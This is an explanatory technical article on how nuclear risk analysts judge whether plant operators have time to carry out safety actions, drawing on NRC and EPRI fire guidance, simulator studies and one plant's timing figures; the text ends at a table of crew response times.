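# Feasibility and time-margin analysis of operator actions in probabilistic risk assessment

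## What the analysis decides and how it arose

Feasibility and time-margin analysis is a method for judging whether people could carry out a safety action in time for it to help. Risk analysts for nuclear power plants apply it to the actions of plant operators. For each action, they estimate how much time the accident would leave and how much time the operators would need. If the operators would need more time than they have, the analysts do not count on the action. Operators may still fail at an action they have time for, so the analysts then judge whether the spare time is enough and estimate the probability of failure.

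US guidance on fires sets out the method most fully. A fire can burn through the cables of several safety systems at once, and many plants plan to respond by sending someone to open a valve or start a pump by hand. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US reactor regulator, published the two main documents, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) and *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines* (NUREG-1921, 2012), the second jointly with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that serves the utilities.

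### Human failures in a risk model

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines the chances of equipment failures and human failures to estimate how often an accident would happen. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) describes the steps. Analysts first name the outcome they want to prevent, usually damage to the fuel in the reactor core. They list the initiating events that could cause it, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often each one occurs. An event tree traces the ways the plant could respond, with a branch wherever a safety function may work or fail. Fault trees show which combinations of smaller failures would disable each system. The analysts multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities of the failures along each sequence in the event tree, then add up the resulting frequencies for sequences that end the same way.

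Human reliability analysis (HRA) identifies the human actions that matter in the risk assessment and estimates how likely they are to fail. The model represents the failure of a required action as a human failure event and assigns it a human error probability (HEP), just as it assigns a pump a probability of not starting.

An invented example shows how the two kinds of failure combine. Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once in a hundred years. A pump should then start automatically, but it fails to start once in a hundred demands. If it fails, an operator must start a second pump by hand. The second pump breaks down on 2 demands in 100, and the analyst gives the event "operators fail to start the second pump" an HEP of 0.01. Either failure would leave the plant without the second pump, so the fault tree joins them with an OR gate, a junction that fails if any of its inputs fails. Their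 combined probability is about 0.03. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is therefore 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.03 per year, or about once in 330,000 years.

If the switch for the second pump is at the far end of the site and nobody could reach it in time, the correct HEP is 1.0, and the frequency becomes 0.01 × 0.01 × 1, or once in 10,000 years. An analyst who left the HEP at 0.01 would make the plant look more than thirty times safer than it is in this sequence. A reader of the model would also conclude that the automatic pump matters little because it appears to have a backup, when in fact every failure of that pump leads to core damage. The NRC uses PRA results to direct its inspections and to judge how serious an equipment failure is, so false credit of this kind can draw attention away from the component that needs it.

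For this reason, EPRI and NRC place a go/no-go feasibility check before any estimate of reliability. If the action cannot succeed, the analyst sets its HEP to 1.0 or, equivalently, gives it no credit in the PRA. Under the PRA standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society, analysts may similarly credit a recovery action only after showing that it is plausible and feasible in the scenario.

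For fires, analysts also check the feasibility of actions they have long accepted. Operators train on their emergency procedures in simulators, and plants have already validated most of the control-room actions in those procedures. But a fire can delay the alarm that prompts such an action or destroy the gauge that operators would read. EPRI and NRC account for the loss of the gauge in the fault tree. If a fire in a given area could disable an indication that operators need, the analyst puts that fire under an OR gate with the human failure event, so the model treats the action as failed whenever the fire disables the indication. The feasibility judgment can change during the analysis, since better fire models and cable studies may rule out an action that looked feasible or show that one that looked infeasible is possible.

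### The timeline

To compare the two times, an analyst has to measure them on the same timeline. EPRI and NRC use one that runs from the start of the event to the moment when the action can no longer help, and they divide it as follows.

| Symbol | Name | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Start time | The start of the event, either the fire itself or the reactor trip (its emergency shutdown) |
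| Tsw | System time window | From T0 until the action no longer helps, typically because damage has become irreversible |
| Tdelay | Delay time | From T0 until the operators acknowledge the cue, the alarm, reading, procedure step or plant condition that tells them to act |
| Tavail | Time available | Tsw − Tdelay |
| Tcog | Cognition time | Detecting the problem, diagnosing it and deciding what to do |
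| Texe | Execution time | Traveling, collecting tools, putting on protective gear and operating the equipment |
| Treqd | Time required | Tcog + Texe |

An action is feasible with respect to time only if Tavail exceeds Treqd, which means that Tdelay + Tcog + Texe must be less than Tsw.

The system time window normally comes from calculations of how heat and coolant behave in the plant, and analysts treat it as a fixed input. They estimate the time required by watching crews in simulators, or by walking or talking through the task with operators.

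In another invented case, a fire opens a leak in a tank, and unless someone closes a valve, a pump that draws on the tank will be damaged beyond repair 60 minutes after the fire starts. A low-level alarm sounds at minute 10 and the crew acknowledges it at once. They need 8 minutes to work out what is wrong and choose the right valve. An operator then needs 12 minutes to fetch a key, walk to the valve and close it. The time available is 60 − 10 = 50 minutes and the time required is 8 + 12 = 20 minutes. The action is feasible, and the operator finishes at minute 30 with 30 minutes to spare.

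If the alarm is instead set to sound at a lower level, it comes at minute 45. The time available shrinks to 15 minutes, while the time required is still 20. The valve closes at minute 65, five minutes after the pump is lost, and the HEP is 1.0. The crew works as fast as before and the window is still an hour long, so an analyst who compared the 20 minutes with the whole window would judge the action feasible in both versions. This is why the delay has to be subtracted first. An alarm at minute 40 would leave exactly 20 minutes, but the action would still fail the rule, because the time available has to be longer than the time required.

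The delay ends when the operators acknowledge the cue, which may be several minutes after the alarm sounds if they are working through fire and emergency procedures together. If they acknowledged the minute-10 alarm at minute 18, the time available would drop from 50 minutes to 42. EPRI and NRC tell analysts to lengthen the delay in such cases when they adapt an existing analysis to fires, and say that the length of the delay after a fire is still a source of uncertainty in the models.

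NUREG-1852 has an older timeline that starts when a person or instrument detects the fire, so it leaves out any fire growth before detection. T0 is detection, T1 the end of diagnosis, T2 the end of the action and T3 the end of the time available. If the alarm at minute 10 in the first invented case were also the first sign of the fire, T1 would fall at 8 minutes, T2 at 20 and T3 at 50, and the verdict would be the same. But an analyst who mixed the two timelines, by counting a 60-minute window from detection when it began at ignition, would give the operators ten minutes they do not have.

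### Feasible and reliable

Having enough time for an action means only that success is possible. In 2007 the NRC distinguished feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if an analysis and a demonstration have both shown that people can perform it within the available time. A demonstration is a timed trial by a real crew under conditions as close to the accident as is practical. For the action to be reliable, different crews must also be able to complete it in time repeatedly, with a high success rate, under somewhat varying conditions. The NRC gives the example of a crew that succeeds once in three attempts, which shows that the action is feasible but not reliable.

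The two differ largely because of what a trial leaves out. In the invented case, the 12 minutes for reaching and closing the valve might come from one crew working under normal conditions. In a real fire, the door may have locked itself, the handwheel may be stiff, charged fire hoses may block the corridor, or a different operator may be slower in a breathing mask. Any of these would matter little with 30 minutes to spare, but with only two minutes to spare, any of them could make the operator too late, even though the action would still count as feasible. The NRC therefore asks for extra time to cover uncertainties that analysts cannot measure individually.

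Failed trials still matter, despite the one-in-three illustration. If a crew cannot finish within the time available, the NRC treats this as a sign that the action is not feasible. The plant may then change the action and try again, for instance by storing a tool beside the valve or assigning more people, or it may show that its estimate of the time available was too pessimistic. Otherwise, it has to protect the equipment by some other means.

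NUREG-1852 and NUREG-1921 treat reliability differently. The criteria in NUREG-1852, published in 2007, are deterministic, so an action either meets them or does not. NUREG-1921 is written for PRA, where reliability is a matter of degree. Once an action has passed the feasibility check, the analyst estimates its HEP for use in the model. An action with an HEP of 0.3 can stay in a PRA, which counts it as failing three times in ten, but it could hardly meet a requirement for a high success rate. The NRC acknowledged that an all-or-none evaluation may not be possible when the task is complex and operators have tens of minutes at most.

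### From Browns Ferry to the fire guidelines

Interest in timing operators during fires goes back to the fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama on March 22, 1975. The NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) describes how a worker checking for air leaks with a lit candle ignited a temporary polyurethane seal around some cables. The fire spread along the cables and badly damaged the room where they converge and the Unit 1 reactor building. Nuclear plants have duplicate sets of safety equipment, called trains, so that one can do the job if another fails. The fire damaged cables belonging to redundant trains, which investigators found had been too close together for the duplication to work. PRA was only just emerging, and the NRC counts the *Reactor Safety Study* of October 1975 as the first full-scope use of its techniques.

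The regulation that followed did not rely on PRA. In November 1980 the NRC published Appendix R, a set of fire protection requirements for plants with operating licenses from before 1979. (Newer plants have similar terms in their licenses.) Its paragraph III.G.2 deals with redundant trains that share a fire area and that the plant needs for hot shutdown, a state in which the nuclear reaction has stopped but the reactor is still hot and needs cooling. The plant must keep one train free of fire damage in one of three ways:

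- a barrier with a three-hour fire rating between the trains;
- more than 20 feet (about 6 meters) of horizontal distance with nothing combustible in between, together with fire detectors and automatic suppression;
- a barrier with a one-hour rating, again with detectors and automatic suppression.

In its 1980 rule, the NRC chose fixed protective features because nobody could predict how a particular fire would start and spread, a rationale it repeated in *Regulatory Expectations with Appendix R Paragraph III.G.2 Operator Manual Actions* (2006). An analyst who asks whether an operator can reach a valve before the fire causes damage has to make some of the predictions that the rule was written to avoid.

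Many of the plants already existed, and some could not easily meet the rule. The NRC let them propose alternatives and granted many exemptions to 60 license holders, including some that allowed operators to act by hand in place of the required separation. In the early 1990s, it emerged that Thermo-Lag, a material many plants had used for their barriers, would not withstand fire for as long as it was rated to. Inspectors later found that a number of plants had neither replaced the material nor separated their trains. Without asking for NRC approval, these plants were relying on operator manual actions, which in fire regulation means actions by hand outside the main control room. Some argued that the rule did not expressly forbid this. At a public meeting in June 2002, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told the NRC that the practice was widespread and predated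 the Thermo-Lag problems.

Reviewing every case separately was likely to be slow. In March 2005 the NRC proposed, in *Fire Protection Program* (2005), to add manual actions to paragraph III.G.2 as a fourth option. A plant using this option would have had to show that its actions were feasible and reliable, and to install detectors and automatic suppression. The NRC acknowledged that relying on manual actions instead of a barrier can raise the risk, significantly if the action is not feasible.

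The proposal lasted a year and drew about 80 comments from 14 individuals and organizations, according to the withdrawal notice, the NRC's second *Fire Protection Program* (2006). Industry commenters called the suppression systems costly and without clear benefit to safety, and they objected to a required time margin with a factor of two. They also pointed out that plants unable to meet the new conditions would still have to request exemptions, which the rule was meant to reduce. The NRC withdrew the proposal for that reason in March 2006. The commissioners had approved the withdrawal a month earlier in *Staff Requirements*, a memorandum from their secretary, Vietti-Cook (2006), which also restated their support for a risk-informed approach to settling fire protection issues.

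After the rule was dropped, the NRC still expected many exemption requests and held that the criteria remained valid for judging them. It therefore published the criteria in October 2007 as NUREG-1852, mainly for its own reviewers. This work was deterministic. For probabilistic analysis, EPRI and the NRC had issued a joint fire PRA method in 2005, but it offered only rough screening values for human error. In 2007 they began a project to produce better estimates. They tried parts of the new method at two plants, released a draft for comment in December 2009 and published NUREG-1921 in July 2012.

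The two lines met in NUREG-1921, which adopts the 2007 definition of a feasible action and requires an action to meet it before analysts assign a probability. EPRI and NRC also concluded that the use of "feasibility" in HRA appears to have begun with the exemption requests under Appendix R, which were licensing arguments about what could substitute for a fire barrier.

NUREG-1852 and NUREG-1921 are guidance, not requirements. The NRC states in its technical reports that binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licenses and orders. EPRI and NRC add that the agency's part in NUREG-1921 does not imply approval of any application of the method. Meeting the criteria of NUREG-1852 does not settle whether a plant complies with the fire regulations, because a reviewer must also consider other layers of protection, such as detectors and automatic suppression. Under the NRC's 2006 position,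 plants subject to Appendix R had to meet paragraph III.G.2 as written, provide an alternative means of shutdown, adopt the risk-informed fire standard NFPA 805, or obtain an exemption. A good demonstration that a crew could act quickly could support a request for an exemption, but could not substitute for the exemption itself.

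## Working out the time available

The time available depends on when the system time window ends and when the operators acknowledge the cue. Analysts find the end of the window by simulating the accident. The timing of the cue also depends on instruments and procedures, and on whether the operators act as soon as they know of a fire or wait until it has disturbed some equipment.

### Finding the end of the window

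The analyst first chooses the outcome that the action has to prevent, which is sometimes the loss of a single pump but more often damage to the reactor core. The PRA standard describes core damage in words, as a core that has lost its water cover and heated up until severe fuel damage is likely, but a simulation requires a numerical threshold. The NRC's *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Specific Success Criteria* (2016), a study of Unit 1 at the Byron plant in Illinois, uses a peak temperature of 2,200°F (1,204°C) in the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel. In the NRC's simulations, the cladding always reached this temperature before it began a runaway reaction with steam, but not so early that the threshold was overly cautious. The right threshold also depends on the software. The NRC used MELCOR, while the recommended threshold for MAAP4, another program, is 1,800°F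 (982°C).

A simulation without any operator action shows when the damage would occur if nobody responded. The NRC's *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Specific Success Criteria* for the Surry and Peach Bottom plants (2011) includes many runs of this kind, some of them meant to set bounds on when operators must act. The deadline for an action usually comes well before the damage, because an overheating reactor takes time to cool after someone opens a valve. The analyst therefore has to repeat the simulation with the action at later and later times. The time available ends between the latest action that prevents the damage and the earliest one that fails to.

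### A loss of feedwater at Byron

In Byron's pressurized-water reactors, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators, where a separate supply of water, the feedwater, boils and takes the heat away. In one set of runs, the NRC simulated the loss of an electrical supply. This loss closes the feedwater valves and disables both a backup feedwater pump and one of the reactor's relief valves. The NRC assumed that the other backup pump, driven by a diesel engine, was also out of service. The steam generators boiled dry 43 to 54 minutes into the simulated accident. The operators can still cool the core by opening the remaining relief valve to let out steam and hot water while a pump forces in cold water, a method called "bleed and feed".

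| Pump available | Bleed and feed begins | Water drops below the top of the fuel | Core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging pump | 20 min | Never | None |
| Charging pump | 40 min | Never | None |
| Charging pump | No operator action | 1 h 45 min | None |
| Safety injection pump | 20 min | 1 h 27 min | 2 h 4 min |
| Safety injection pump | 40 min | 1 h 18 min | 1 h 52 min |

A charging pump can push water into the reactor at the high pressures of this accident, but a safety injection pump cannot. A single relief valve could not keep the pressure low enough for the safety injection pump to work throughout the accident. When the operators opened the valve at 20 minutes, the pump delivered water from minute 21 until rising pressure stopped the flow at minute 46. When they opened it at 40 minutes, the pump delivered nothing until the core was already damaged.

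In the last row's run, the operators acted at 40 minutes and the core was still damaged at 1 hour 52 minutes. An analyst who took that later time as the end of the window would wrongly conclude that they had more than an hour to spare. With only this pump and one valve, acting at 20 minutes delayed the damage by 12 minutes but did not prevent it. With the charging pump, the core survived even when nobody acted, so the action had no deadline within the simulation. The window therefore depends on the accident sequence and the equipment working in it, and an analyst cannot look up a single value for "bleed and feed".

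Earlier human actions can also change the window. The pumps that circulate the reactor's water also add heat to it. In the first run in the table, the operators had the relief valve open from minute 20 and shut down the last of these pumps by minute 30, and the steam generators lasted 54 minutes. In the second run, they did both 20 minutes later, and the steam generators lasted 43 minutes. The analyst can therefore reasonably treat the window as a fixed input only after settling what the crew did beforehand.

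The Byron study also includes runs that give a lower bound on the time available. In one, a pipe break leaves a hole 1.66 inches (4.2 cm) across, and the plant again has no feedwater. The reactor shuts down after about a minute, and the conditions for entering the bleed-and-feed procedure arise at about 15 minutes. With a charging pump and one relief valve, operators who started bleed-and-feed as late as 55 minutes after the shutdown still prevented core damage. They therefore had at least 40 minutes, and perhaps more, since the NRC tried no later start with that equipment.

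In the same accident, whether the operators' response counts as a success depends on which outcome the analyst chooses to prevent. When the operators began at 35 minutes, the water still dropped below the top of the fuel at minute 49, although the cladding barely warmed. This response succeeded by the 2,200°F marker, but it would have counted as a failure if the analyst had chosen uncovered fuel as the outcome to prevent. In the table's two runs with core damage, the fuel was damaged 37 and 34 minutes after it was uncovered, which is longer than many of the actions that analysts have to judge.

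### What delays the cue

Part of the delay is physical. In the pipe-break case, most of the 15 minutes is spent waiting for the water in every steam generator to fall below the level at which the procedure applies. Likewise, an alarm on a leaking tank sounds only after the tank has drained to the alarm setting. A faster crew cannot shorten this part of the delay, but an engineer can by moving the alarm setting or adding an instrument.

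The cue for an action is often a step in a written procedure, so the delay before the cue includes everything the crew does before reaching that step. After losing feedwater at Byron, operators would start with the general procedure for a reactor trip, check that the reactor and turbine had shut down, line up the safety equipment, and only then move to the procedure that calls for bleed and feed. In a fire, they may have to follow a second procedure at the same time.

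Fire can also produce false cues. Damaged cables may set off alarms or start and stop equipment, and the crew has to work out which signals to believe. EPRI and NRC give the example of an operator who shuts down a healthy pump because of a false high-temperature alarm. A false high core temperature reading is easier to dismiss if neighboring readings are steady, but checking them takes time.

The guidance is not entirely consistent about where to count that time. EPRI and NRC tell analysts to extend the delay when a fire causes false alarms, but they also say that identifying invalid readings adds to the time required. The choice doesn't affect feasibility, because the operator finishes at the same time either way, but it does affect the time margin, which is the spare time as a percentage of the time required. In the earlier example of the leaking tank, 50 minutes are available and 20 are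 required. If sorting out false alarms takes another 5 minutes, adding them to the delay leaves 45 minutes available and a margin of 125%. Adding them to the time required raises it to 25 minutes and reduces the margin to 100%.

Analysts are told to lengthen the delay after a fire but not by how many minutes, which helps to explain why EPRI and NRC regard the delay as uncertain. They also include in it factors such as how fast the fire grows, how soon a detector responds and how air moves through the room. However, fire PRAs usually represent detection and firefighting with statistical curves drawn from past fires, so the model may already include these effects in a form that the analyst cannot separate out. Any error in the delay produces an equal error in the time available, so when the spare time is short, whether the action is judged feasible can depend on the least certain number in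 the calculation.

### Preventive and reactive clocks

The NRC distinguishes two kinds of manual action in a fire. Operators take preventive actions because a fire is in a certain place, without waiting for further symptoms. They take reactive actions when they see that equipment has malfunctioned, and must first diagnose the problem.

NUREG-1852 illustrates both preventive and reactive actions with a fire that could cause a reactor's relief valves to open when they shouldn't, draining coolant from the reactor. Pulling the right fuses keeps the valves shut, or closes them if they have already opened. In the preventive example, the crew needs 5 minutes to detect and locate the fire. Briefing an operator, walking to the cabinet, pulling the fuses and reporting back take another 4 minutes. The total is 9 minutes of the 20 allowed.

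In the reactive version, the crew locates the fire in the same 5 minutes, and the valves open 2 minutes later. Noticing this and contacting an operator takes 1.5 minutes, and going to the cabinet, handling the fuses and reporting takes another 3. The time required is 4.5 minutes, half as much as before, because it is counted from the opening of the valves. But the operator finishes 11.5 minutes into the event instead of 9, and coolant has been escaping for the last 4.5. The time required should be compared with the time between the opening of the valves and serious damage, not with the 20 minutes from the preventive version.

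A fire could disturb the equipment at any time, so the analyst has to assume it does so at the moment that leaves the operators the least time. That moment is often early. For example, losing feedwater soon after the reactor shuts down is generally worse than losing it later, when the plant has already removed some of the heat. The NRC uses an emergency diesel generator as an example of a case where a later failure is worse. If the fire cuts off the generator's cooling water before the generator is needed, the operators would probably keep it switched off until the water returns. If the water fails while the generator is running and supplying power, the engine could fail in 3 minutes, which is less than the 4.5 minutes that even the simple fuse-pulling job takes.

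The preventive clock is safe to use only if the operator acts before the fire damages the equipment. Where the fire could plausibly cause damage first, the NRC tells analysts to include the time needed to check the equipment and correct it by hand. The experts it consulted went further and argued for measuring the time available from the earliest moment the fire could affect the equipment. If the fire starts right beside the cable, this leaves little of the extra time a preventive action would otherwise have.

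NUREG-1852 is unclear about where time zero falls. Its appendix on timelines measures the time for a reactive action from the equipment failure, while a footnote in the next appendix keeps time zero at fire detection. The two are compatible if the analyst draws one timeline from detection and marks the failure on it, so that the minutes before the failure count as delay. Otherwise the analysis may credit the crew with minutes in which it had no reason to act.

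### Pessimistic and best estimates

An analyst can deliberately underestimate the time available. The NRC accepts a calculation that assumes the fire instantly destroys everything in the room but is detected late. No real fire behaves like this, but the assumption covers fast fires, slow detectors and unlucky locations without modeling any of them. Alternatively, the analyst can make a best estimate by simulating particular fires, estimating when each would damage the equipment, and then allowing separately for the uncertainties.

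The pessimistic calculation takes little effort, and its errors are mostly on the safe side. But it can lead the analyst to reject actions that would have worked, which makes the model overstate the risk. It can also make similar plants look different. The NRC undertook the Byron study partly because some plant owners had used conservative methods and others best estimates, so plants that should behave alike had different success criteria.

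A best estimate takes more modeling and can overstate the time, but greater realism can have a large effect. Kaspar, Ratté and colleagues (2022) report in *Integrated Fire Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Modeling in Support of Operational Efficiency* that earlier work by part of their team halved the calculated core damage frequency when applied to one critical fire scenario. That reduction came from modeling the fire and the firefighters together, so it doesn't measure how much time operators would gain. For routine use, they propose adding realism in steps. For example, their screening method models how heat travels into a cable but still gives no credit for fire protection systems.

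Whether an assumption is pessimistic also depends on the action. Assuming that only one pump works is cautious for core cooling, but it can overstate the time available for other actions. In the Byron pipe-break case, the emergency pumps draw on a storage tank, and operators must switch them to another source when the tank runs low. The tank reaches that level after 5 hours 38 minutes with one high-pressure pump running, but after only 1 hour 32 minutes with all of them running. An analyst who assumed one pump could therefore overestimate the time available for the switch by about four hours.

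If an action takes longer than the time available under pessimistic assumptions, the NRC lets the plant argue that the action is still feasible. The plant may explain how those assumptions understated the time and why realistic ones would clearly leave enough. If the effect of the assumptions is hard to estimate, the plant may have to do new calculations. This is fair in principle, since an action that is too slow for an impossibly severe fire may still be fast enough for any realistic one. But the argument needs testing, because a plant can use it only when it already wants a different result.

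Suppose a pessimistic calculation assumes that fire destroys a valve's cable at the moment of detection, leaving 15 minutes before serious damage, while the operator action takes 20. A fire model then shows that the cable would survive for 25 minutes. An operator who starts on detection would now finish 5 minutes before the cable fails. A crew that waits for the valve to malfunction would still have only 15 minutes, because the cue and the damage both come 25 minutes later. A more realistic estimate of the fire's speed can therefore make the preventive action feasible, but not the reactive one unless plant conditions have eased in the meantime.

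Even the preventive case is weaker than it looks, because the pessimistic assumption had covered all the uncertainty about the fire. Once the analyst removes it, that uncertainty needs its own allowance. If a plausible fire could reach the cable in 15 minutes, an estimate of 25 minutes does not show that a 20-minute action is feasible. A plant also cannot use the same minutes both to make the action fit and to allow for a slow crew.

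Recalculation should also be able to reduce the credit given to an action. At Byron, the best-estimate runs led the NRC to propose two changes to its model of bleed and feed in accidents without a pipe break. The model would require one relief valve instead of two if a charging pump works, and would give no credit if no charging pump works. An analyst who recalculates only the actions that have failed will find corrections that add credit and miss those that remove it.

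## Working out the time required

Analysts have to get the time required by timing people or asking them, whereas they can calculate the time available from the physics of the plant. The time required consists of cognition time and execution time, which often need different methods.

### From the first sign to the final check

For a fire, the NRC expects the analyst to count all of the following:

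- The control-room staff notice signs of a fire, confirm it and work out where it is.
- They find the fire plan and the procedures for that location.
- They inform the rest of the plant and call out the fire brigade.
- They contact the operator who will carry out the action and explain what to do.
- The operator collects the procedure, a radio, tools and any protective equipment.
- The operator travels to the equipment and carries out the action, waiting if another step has to come first.
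- The operator reports back, and the crew confirms that the action has had the desired effect.

Most of the time required passes before anyone touches the equipment, so it is easy to leave out. In the invented case of the leaking tank, turning the handwheel might take only 2 of the operator's 12 minutes, and operators could well answer "two minutes" if an analyst asked how long the valve takes to close.

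The list starts at the first sign of fire, so it may include minutes before the crew acknowledges the cue. An analyst who uses the list with the later EPRI and NRC timeline has to count those minutes as delay, not as time required.

### Sources of timing data

Some ways of timing an action reproduce much more of the real task than others. The table lists them roughly from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

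| Source | What people do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator run | A crew responds to a simulated accident in a replica control room | Does not cover work elsewhere in the plant |
| Timed demonstration | A crew carries out the action in the plant, as far as safety allows | There is no real fire, and often only one crew takes part |
| Job performance measure | Trainers time operators on one set task | Operators already know which task they have to do |
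| Walk-through | Operators act out the steps on location | Some steps are only pretended |
| Talk-through | Operators discuss the procedure and estimate the time for each step | Nobody measures anything |
| Judgement | An analyst or expert estimates the time | Estimates tend to be too short |

The order is only rough, because the best source depends on which part of the action the analyst is timing. EPRI and NRC consider simulator runs the best source for cognition time. They point to job performance measures, walk-throughs and talk-throughs for execution time. In many fires the crew diagnoses the problem in the control room and an operator acts elsewhere, so the analyst adds a cognition time from the simulator to an execution time from the plant.

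Simulator runs are most useful when a fire has damaged some of the instruments. If all the instruments work, diagnosis should take about as long as in any other accident, because the emergency procedures are based on symptoms rather than causes. If some readings are missing or false, the crew may need longer, and analysts cannot easily estimate how much longer without watching a crew try.

Analysts can also reuse the time from an action they have already assessed. The two actions must be similar in task, timing, distance and surroundings. If the new action clearly takes no longer than the old one, the old time can be used as an upper limit.

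For a talk-through, EPRI and NRC recommend asking more than one person, ideally people who would do the job themselves. The group should break the task into steps, follow the actual procedure and discuss what could slow the work down before anyone estimates the time. These interviews can also reveal informal rules that even the training staff may not know about. For example, crews at some plants work through the fire procedures alongside the emergency procedures, while crews at others finish the emergency procedures first. An analyst who assumes the wrong order could estimate that the operator sets out much earlier than they really would.

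### Estimates that run short

When the NRC compared estimates with inspections, real events and other evidence, it found that actions often took longer than expected. In the most extreme case, a task estimated at 30 minutes took nearly 90 in a fairly realistic demonstration. The task was complex, requiring operators to line up, start and control a whole train of a water injection system. In some other cases the difference was small. The NRC also cited an older handbook of human reliability analysis, NUREG/CR-1278 (1983), which says that times estimated by judgment are often too low and that actual times twice as long should not be surprising.

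One extreme case does not justify tripling every estimate. But if 40 minutes are available for an action, an untested estimate of 30 minutes is weak evidence that operators can finish in time, because an error of the size the handbook describes would mean the action takes 60 minutes.

A demonstration measures the time instead of estimating it, which should remove most of this error. But the NRC warned, based on the comparison, that if people preparing for a fire fail to foresee some of the delays that occur in a demonstration, there are probably others that neither the planning nor the demonstration has revealed.

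### Choosing a figure from a range

Crews differ in how long they take, so the analyst has to decide which time to use. EPRI and NRC give the example of a valve that an operator has to align by hand. The quickest response takes 15 to 20 minutes, and training records show that all 65 crews who tried it finished within 35 minutes. The analyst should use 35 minutes rather than 20.

If 30 minutes were available, an analyst who put the time required at 20 minutes would count on the action, although some crews might need 35. EPRI and NRC therefore recommend collecting a range of times, especially when the time required is close to the time available. When there is plenty of time, a rough upper limit is enough. In their example, the window is six hours and the cue comes at 90 minutes, so the operators have 270 minutes and it makes no difference whether the valve action takes 35 minutes or 40.

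Times from 65 crews are far better evidence than most actions have, but they do not establish that 35 minutes is the maximum. If 1 in 22 crews needed longer, a random sample of 65 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. The crews were also timed in training, without a real fire.

### What a demonstration leaves out

The NRC wants a plant to demonstrate each action at least once, unless the plant can rely on a demonstration of a very similar action. The demonstration should cover as much of the event as is reasonable. The control-room crew sees simulated readings, works out what is needed and sends someone to do it, while an observer times every stage.

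Even a thorough demonstration leaves out much of what makes a fire difficult. Smoke and toxic gas can spread to rooms near the fire. Alarms, firefighting equipment and people shouting instructions make it hard to hear. The floor may be wet, and if the ventilation fails, the operator may have to work in heat and humidity. Damage to equipment may expose the area to radiation, in which case the operator has to put on protective clothing first.

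The operator may also be farther away or busier than in the demonstration. Someone doing routine maintenance on the far side of the plant may have to put equipment back in order before leaving it. The NRC asks plants to allow for situations like this if they are typical, but not if they are rare.

Some steps are too risky to perform while the reactor is running, so the operator may have to stand at a valve and describe turning the handwheel, which does not measure how long turning it takes. The NRC prefers plants to time such steps when it is safe, for instance while the reactor is shut down. Otherwise, the plant should collect several independent estimates.

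People also behave differently when the danger is real. A crew in a demonstration knows that nothing will happen if it is late, so it feels little of the fear or time pressure of a fire. Operators differ in strength, in how well they remember procedures and in how comfortable they are in a breathing mask, and some teams work together more smoothly than others. The NRC does not assume that these differences cause long delays among trained staff, but it asks plants to check for each action whether they do.

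A plant can include some of these conditions in the demonstration by having operators wear breathing apparatus and use their radios through it, dimming the lights, or adding noise. The more realistic the demonstration is, the less time the plant has to add for the conditions it left out.

### Flattering results

A plant can, even unintentionally, make an action look faster than it would be in a real fire by preparing the equipment before a timed demonstration. If the organizers put the keys, ladder and gloves beside the valve, the measured time leaves out the time an operator would spend finding them. If they loosen a handwheel that is usually stiff, the measured time is also too short. The NRC calls this preconditioning and tells plants to avoid it. Equipment should be where it would be in a real fire, and if a type of valve tends to stick, the demonstration should assume that it sticks.

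The NRC wants the crew being timed to be an established one, chosen at random and not only from those who trained most recently. Random selection prevents a plant from picking its best crew, but timing a single crew cannot show how much crews differ, and that crew is as likely to be faster than the typical crew as slower.

For complex actions, the NRC recommends repeating the demonstration periodically. This gives more crews practice and can show whether changes to the plant, such as a blocked route, have made the action slower. If the plant keeps the time from each demonstration, it also collects a range of times, which a single demonstration cannot provide.

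### The figures from one plant

Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation's *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions* (2014) shows how a plant worked out the time required. In one case, a fire in a corridor damages the cables of three valves that release steam from the steam generators. An operator must then control or close the valves by hand from another part of the building.

The plant timed several operators as they simulated the work, starting from a room next to the control room. Each valve took 9 minutes. The fire could disable both the radios and the public address system, so the plant assumed the operator would have to walk back to the control room for instructions between valves. It therefore timed each of the three trips from the starting room.

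| Part of the response | Minutes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the fire | 4 | Calculation for smoke detectors |
| Diagnosing the need to act | 7 | The procedure's layout and crews observed in fire drills |
| Operating three valves | 27 | Timed walks, 9 minutes each |
| Walking back to the control room | 15 | Timed walks, 5 minutes each |
| Repeating back instructions | 3 | Allowance, 1 minute per valve |
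| Opening electronic doors with a key | 3 | Allowance |
| Entering the radiation-controlled area | 2 | Typical time for entry |
| Differences between people | 3 | Allowance |
| **Total** | **64** | |

The time required is 60 minutes, excluding the first 4 minutes, which are delay. Operating the valves takes less than half of the 60 minutes. The plant's estimate is slightly conservative because it includes three walks back, although the plant's general method leaves out the walk back after the last valve.

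The allowance for differences between people is harder to defend. The 3-minute allowance is about a tenth of the 27 minutes for operating the valves, whereas in the example with 65 crews the upper limit was about twice the quickest time. The size of the allowance makes no difference in this case. According to the plant's calculations, the valves can stay in the wrong position for at least 200 minutes without harm to the reactor, which leaves 196 minutes after detection. The operator would finish in time even if everything took three times as long. If only 65 minutes were available after detection, the same 3-minute allowance could determine whether the action counted as reliable.

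### How much crews differ

Simulator studies give a more direct measure of the differences. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft collection of human performance data by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra for the NRC, includes a study of four crews from a US plant. In the simulated accident, the plant lost the cooling water for several systems and the water that protects the seals of the reactor coolant pumps. The crews had to stop those pumps and start the positive displacement pump. They had not trained for losing both water supplies at once.

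| Minutes after the reactor trip | Crew 1 | Crew 2 | Crew 3 | Crew 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed that cooling water was lost | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Stopped the reactor coolant pumps | 8.5 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| Started the positive displacement pump | Never | Never | Never | Never |

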